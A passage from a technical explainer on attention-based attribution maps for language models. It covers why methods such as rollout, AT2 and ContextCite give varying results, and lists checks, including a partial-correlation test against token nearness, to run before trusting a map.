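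The task probably explains some of rollout's variation too. LongRA places distractors between the related words, so a method has to find a particular word in the middle of the text. A short biographical prompt has less irrelevant text, and its opening often names the person, so a preference for early tokens may do less harm there. Average attention's results vary with the model instead. It worked well on Llama-3-8B and badly on Phi-3-mini. AT2 reduced that problem by learning a weight for each head.

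Results also depend on what the scores are tested against. In some of the RIFT experiments, rollout did better relative to RIFT when the scores were tested against gradients instead of replacements. A method that predicts the effects of tiny changes to an embedding won't necessarily predict the effects of replacing or deleting a word.

Studies also differ in which rows of the attention matrix they use. The ContextCite comparison uses attention scores from every token of a generated sentence, including those where the model writes names and numbers. HETA uses only the first answer token for its science questions, and RIFT uses only the last prompt position. A poor result for a single row doesn't rule out a good result for the full sentence.

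### Checks before trusting a map

A few extra runs on prompts like the ones of interest are more informative than a method's average result on a benchmark:

1. Check the target and the row. Run the saved prompt and response through the model again, and confirm that the log-probabilities match those from generation and that the row is the one before the target token.
2. Replace some high-scoring tokens and some randomly chosen ones, at least twice each, with plausible alternatives of the same length. If the high-scoring tokens don't have larger effects, the map isn't useful for this prompt.
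3. Remove high-scoring passages together as well as separately, in case two of them contain the same fact.
4. Move the relevant passage to the beginning, middle and end of the prompt. Its score should change only as much as its measured effect does.
5. Compare the map with scores that ignore the text, such as nearness to the readout position, all the weight on the first token, and random numbers.

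For the last check, we can calculate how much of the map's agreement with the measured effects remains after taking nearness into account. Let r_ME be the rank correlation between map and effects, r_MN between map and nearness, and r_NE between nearness and effects. The partial correlation is

(r_ME − r_MN r_NE) / √((1 − r_MN²)(1 − r_NE²))

Suppose the map has a correlation of 0.5 with the effects, and nearness has a correlation of 0.6 with them. If the map's correlation with nearness is 0.8, its partial correlation with the effects is only 0.04, so the map adds almost nothing to token distance. If its correlation with nearness is 0.1, the partial correlation is 0.55, and the map contains information that distance doesn't. For a map that is high at both ends, the average map from other prompts of the same length and format is a better baseline, because nearness can't represent a U-shaped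 preference.
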